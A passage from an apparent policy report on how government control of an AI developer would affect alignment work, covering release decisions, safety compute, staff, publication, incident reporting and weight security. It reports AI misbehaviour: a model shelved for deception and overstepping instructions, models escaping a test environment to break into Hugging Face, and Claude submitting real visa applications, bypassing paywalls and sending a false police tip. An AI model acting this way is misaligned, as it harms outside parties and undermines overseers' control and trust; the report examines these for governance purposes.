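An exercise can show how people might respond to a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. RAND's designers chose the Chinese programme and the company's announcement, so even if all six groups had recommended nationalisation, that would not be evidence that such a crisis will happen. Further runs with similar players would mainly measure how those players think.

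Players in these exercises also avoid most of what makes real decisions difficult. The exercise ends after two hours, and no researcher resigns in protest, no judge suspends the order, and nobody has to find out six months later whether the retrained model works. A real president might also ignore the advice. Exercises are better at exposing gaps in planning. For example, an official may discover that nobody in the room can assess a company's technical claims.

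Written scenarios can also mislead because readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. The choice of scenarios can build in a conclusion too. A separate RAND report described eight futures, including "The New '90s", in which centralised development strengthens the United States, and "Cold War 2", in which decentralised development strengthens China. Neither scenario can be used to test whether centralisation or decentralisation would have these effects, because the scenarios assume them.

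*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a forecast by six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. In a three-hour meeting, they estimated who would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming it appeared in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model.

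| How the government would lead the project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |
| Total | 34% |

The participants assigned only 7 of the 34 percentage points to openly coercive routes, namely nationalisation and legal compulsion. They thought officials would prefer arrangements that kept private talent willing to work. The true figure for commandeering could be higher, because companies might join a consortium under threat and because the definition leaves out weaker forms of control, such as a government vetoing releases without acquiring the model.

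On average, the experts put the probability of any government-led project at 40 per cent, and the forecasters put it at 28 per cent. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The average 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, which is too wide for Larkfield or its regulators to plan for only one outcome. The group was also small, with eleven people, and nobody has shown that such methods work well for events without close precedents.

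## Consequences for alignment work

Alignment researchers depend on decisions that others at their company make. Executives decide whether to hold back a model, managers allocate chips, and lawyers review reports before outsiders can read them. A government that took control of a developer would take over some of these decisions, even if it had no interest in alignment.

### Who can stop a release

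On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The fault was closely tied to the model's main attraction. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers expected the model to be much better at working without human help. A general might value a model that could keep planning supply routes after losing contact with headquarters, but he would have no use for one that lied to him about the routes. An official in charge of OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too, but he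 might also have accepted more deception in return for more persistence.

The decision hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month. The timing was also convenient. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time when companies were under pressure over safety.

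A company executive makes the final decision on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI had already slowed its training that summer, after several of its models escaped from a test environment in July. The models were running a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large run until 28 August. In a later test based on the incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The pause cannot account for all of this improvement, because OpenAI had been working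 on several alignment methods for much longer. But pauses like these would be easy to cut if an official set a delivery date, because nobody outside the company sees them.

A priority order would leave Larkfield free to hold back a new model, since it can usually reject an order for something it does not yet sell. Withdrawing an existing model would be harder. If Larkfield discovered that a model deceived people, it could stop providing it to the banks the same day, but it would have to keep providing it to the navy until the navy or the Commerce Department let it stop.

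Under a direction, an official would set the release date, which might be later than the developer's. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The government's concern was security. An official who worried mainly about hackers might delay a model that Larkfield considered ready and speed up the release of one that had failed its alignment tests.

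After a full takeover, the government could hold back every developer's model at once, so none would lose customers by waiting. But it could also let the person who needed a model for next month's operation decide whether its test results were good enough. Admiral Rickover avoided this conflict by giving his engineers technical authority separate from the schedule, but a takeover would not create that separation by itself.

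### Chips for safety experiments

Private developers do not always give safety research the computing power they promise. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Developers can also put safety first when their managers want to. In April 2026 Anthropic imposed a month-long freeze on all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that more than a tenth of the environments had problems, and that some rewarded the model for cheating. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features.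 But it needed the freeze partly because it had been producing environments faster than it could check them, even without a government telling it to hurry.

Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 chips. Customers use 50,000, training uses 45,000 and safety research uses 5,000. The navy then places a priority order that needs 20,000. If every group gives up the same share, safety research loses 1,000 chips. But safety research is easy to cut because it brings in no revenue. If Larkfield's managers protect their customers and their next model, safety research could lose all 5,000 chips, and the company would still need to find another 15,000.

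The navy could prevent this by writing the safety tests into its contract. Larkfield would then have to run them to fill the order, so it could no longer put them off until afterward. This would protect tests of the navy's own model better than it would protect research on how to align the next one, which no single customer has much reason to order.

Officials could direct a developer to reserve a fixed number of chips for safety, which no American law requires today. In a full takeover, they would decide which uses of the chips came first. A state laboratory without paying customers could give alignment research more chips than any private company does. But in a war, officials would have to choose between running an experiment that might prevent a disaster in two years and answering an intelligence analyst's question that evening. The evidence on how a takeover would change chip allocation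 is weak, because developers do not routinely publish how they divide their chips, so nobody could compare a company's allocation before and after.

### Researchers who can leave

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

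Staff objected again in the dispute over Claude. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. The D.C. Circuit lists employees of both companies among those who filed briefs for Anthropic in a personal capacity. They were supporting a competitor against an important customer of their employers. The signatories were self-selected, so the letter and the briefs cannot show how many of their colleagues agreed or would have resigned.

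Surveys give a broader picture, but the best-known ones are old and cover different topics. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. A large majority opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer opposed work on military logistics. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University, surveyed 160 American AI professionals and found that most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. The two results are compatible, since such projects include much more than weapons. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. This is poor evidence of support for a takeover, because the question was about regulation.

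Many researchers want the government to be involved in safety. Anthropic reported in August that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. The same people might welcome a government order to slow down but resign if told to build a targeting system.

A priority order for the existing model would require little from most staff, but a direction to retrain the model would depend on a few specialists. If the ten people who understood the training system refused, Larkfield could not easily replace them. Alignment researchers may be especially likely to refuse, because many joined to make AI safer. If they did, the company would lose the people most likely to notice problems with the retraining.

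In a takeover, many staff would need security clearances, which the United States normally grants only to its citizens. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers at American institutions whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. It found that 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those from China have since become American citizens, so we can't tell from these figures how many people a clearance rule would exclude, but the number would be large. Officials can make exceptions, as they did for Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè, who worked on the atomic bomb as Italian citizens while Italy was at war with the United States.

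Government employment could also help some researchers speak freely, because a civil servant on a fixed salary does not lose money when a bad test result delays a product, as staff who own shares in the developer do. Researchers with security clearances could read intelligence about how foreign governments misuse AI.

### Publishing and outside testing

The US government has tried before to restrict academic research it considered dangerous. Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in cryptography. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key.

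In 1977 a letter with no official authority delayed the circulation of cryptography research at MIT. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote that July to the engineering society organising a conference at Cornell University. He warned that presenting papers on cryptography there might break the arms export laws. MIT stopped posting out copies of a paper on the new RSA cipher while its lawyers considered the matter. Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, presented his students' papers himself, because the university could defend him in court more easily than it could defend them. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

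The following year the NSA had the Patent Office issue a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. He and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials settled on a voluntary scheme that let authors send papers to the NSA before publication and ignore its advice if they disagreed. Davida, who sat on the panel, opposed even the voluntary scheme. The NSA asked for few changes in the following years.

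RSA later protected online shopping and banking. The NSA had reason to worry, because foreign governments and criminals also got better encryption. The academics could resist because they worked for universities and could take their case to the newspapers. But a researcher at an AI developer that the government had taken over would have signed a secrecy agreement, and the people she was arguing with would control her employer.

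Most alignment research is less useful to an enemy than a cipher. A method for detecting deception in a model would help whoever used it, and Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used it too. Publishing a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards is more dangerous.

Outside testers currently depend mainly on the developers' consent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act against it. Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In a later risk report, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to its technical staff and some outside reviewers, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the company's board, can demand an outside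 audit of these reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Britain's government testers also rely on cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

A priority order would not stop Larkfield from publishing research or working with METR on its commercial model, though outsiders could not test the navy's version on a secret network. A direction could force Larkfield to give government testers more time and deeper access than any company now offers, but it could also ban all other outside testers. A takeover would probably leave only testers with security clearances, and the government would choose them. They might be excellent, but a university researcher without a clearance who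 had an unusual idea about how models deceive people could not test it on Larkfield's models.

### When something goes wrong

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four types, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and bypassing restrictions to reach paywalled data. In one case a model was meant to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them.

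Anthropic had told the White House and each agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds, and the public still learned what kinds of thing the model had done.

Public reports have already led developers to faults they had missed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In August, while gathering records for METR to review, its staff found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. They then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious,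 according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Without OpenAI's announcement and METR's request, Anthropic might not have found any of the four cases.

A secret reporting system could serve some of the same purposes if officials passed each report on to every developer. Companies might even be more candid under such a system because, as Hoefer points out, a full account of what engineers knew and when can also help someone suing the company. Compulsory reporting would also fill gaps in current rules. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

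In October the White House began to build a federal system for reporting AI incidents. Its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to design the process. The next day three agencies published voluntary guidance that covers near-misses and cases where a model breaks its operator's controls without harming anyone outside. A company could otherwise keep such events to itself. But in his earlier memorandum, Michael had counted Anthropic's hostility in the press against the company, so a developer may hesitate to send him a frank account of a model that got out of control.

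A priority order would not change Larkfield's reporting on its commercial model. If the model misbehaved on the navy's secret network, Larkfield might never hear of it and so be unable to fix the cause. A direction could stop Larkfield from publishing its reports, which might conflict with other governments' rules. OpenAI already has a framework for meeting its duties under Californian and EU law. A valid federal order would probably override the Californian duties, but the company could still breach the European ones.

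After a takeover, the officials who decided whether to disclose an incident would also be responsible for it. The Philadelphia police learned in early October that Claude had sent them a false tip about a homicide in July, and they publicly criticised the delay. If a classified model had sent the tip, officials might have told the police nothing, just as officials told nobody downwind of Hanford about the Green Run.

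### Guarding the weights

The strongest argument for a government role is that it could help protect developers from theft, since a private company has no intelligence service to warn it about foreign spies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) concluded that developers would need help from national security agencies to withstand attacks by the most capable states. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of these companies should become a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

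Developers have been improving their own defences. In the spring Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold its model weights, and set its computing clusters to block unapproved outgoing traffic. Besides the vetting and guarded sites that Aschenbrenner proposed, the state could share intelligence about planned attacks and have some of the country's best hackers test developers' defences by trying to break in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

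Government agencies also lose secrets. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the next year attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted British hospitals. If the navy kept a copy of Larkfield's model on its own servers under a priority order, thieves could try to steal it from the navy as well as from Larkfield.

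Developers could accept much of this help voluntarily. A government direction would be useful if a company refused to spend enough. A takeover would allow the strictest limits on staff, but it would give researchers who disliked those limits another reason to leave.

Strict security can also hinder alignment work, because some researchers need access to a model's weights to study its internal workings. If a security officer cut the number of Larkfield employees with access from 200 to 20, spies would have fewer people to bribe, but some of the researchers looking for signs of deception in the model would have to wait for time in a guarded room.

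The model itself is another threat. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computers alone could not contain its most capable models, and it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Security agencies have decades of experience in keeping spies out, but containing a model is as new to them as it is to anyone else.

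### Safeguards and their limits

A government could avoid some of these harms through careful arrangements, but others would remain under any form of compulsion.

| Route | Harm that safeguards could prevent | Harm that would remain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to delay | One official sets the deadline and judges the tests | The company can no longer simply refuse | Moderate: OpenAI's decisions in 2026 and nuclear history |
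| Computing capacity | Military work displaces safety tests | Officials can change the ranking in an emergency | Weak: few public figures |
| Staff | Managers punish people who object | People who reject the work leave | Good that some would object, weak on how many would leave |
| Publication and testing | Officials shut out every independent tester | The developer cannot publish against the state's wishes | Moderate: cryptography and wartime patents |
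| Incident reports | Nobody outside the project learns of a failure | The state decides which failures others hear about | Good that public reports help, weak on secret sharing |
| Security of weights | Alignment researchers lose access | The state can use or alter its copy without the developer | Moderate on the need for help, weak on takeovers |

A security-cleared safety office modelled on the navy's would help with most of the preventable harms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something close to this for private developers, with independent examiners working inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. The examiners would need specific evidence to review. On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards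 safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. An examiner could refuse to let a run continue until she had read the documentation and the developer had answered her questions.

Researchers who disagreed with the examiner would need another way to raise their concerns. American law already lets intelligence employees and contractors take an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general. This process can fail when the concern involves powerful people. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine from Congress for weeks, although the inspector general had judged it urgent. Congress could let AI researchers go directly to its intelligence committees and forbid managers from revoking their clearances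 in retaliation.

Legislators need to know about a developer's incidents to ask about them. In 2026 Representative Greg Casar pressed Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must report incidents to company leaders and to the government. He also asked whether the company would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had guardrails against further incidents, and complained that its first reply had not answered his questions. He could do this openly because the incidents were publicly known. If the government took control of a developer and classified its failures, most members of Congress would not hear of them, so the law would have to require regular reports to the members allowed to see them.

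None of these measures would give Larkfield back the power to refuse. A president who wanted a model could still overrule the safety office or replace its head. Congress could make that harder by requiring whoever overruled the office to sign a statement of the risk and send it to the intelligence committees within a week. People are more careful about a risk when they have to sign for it, and the navy has a similar requirement for experts who waive a safety standard on a submarine.
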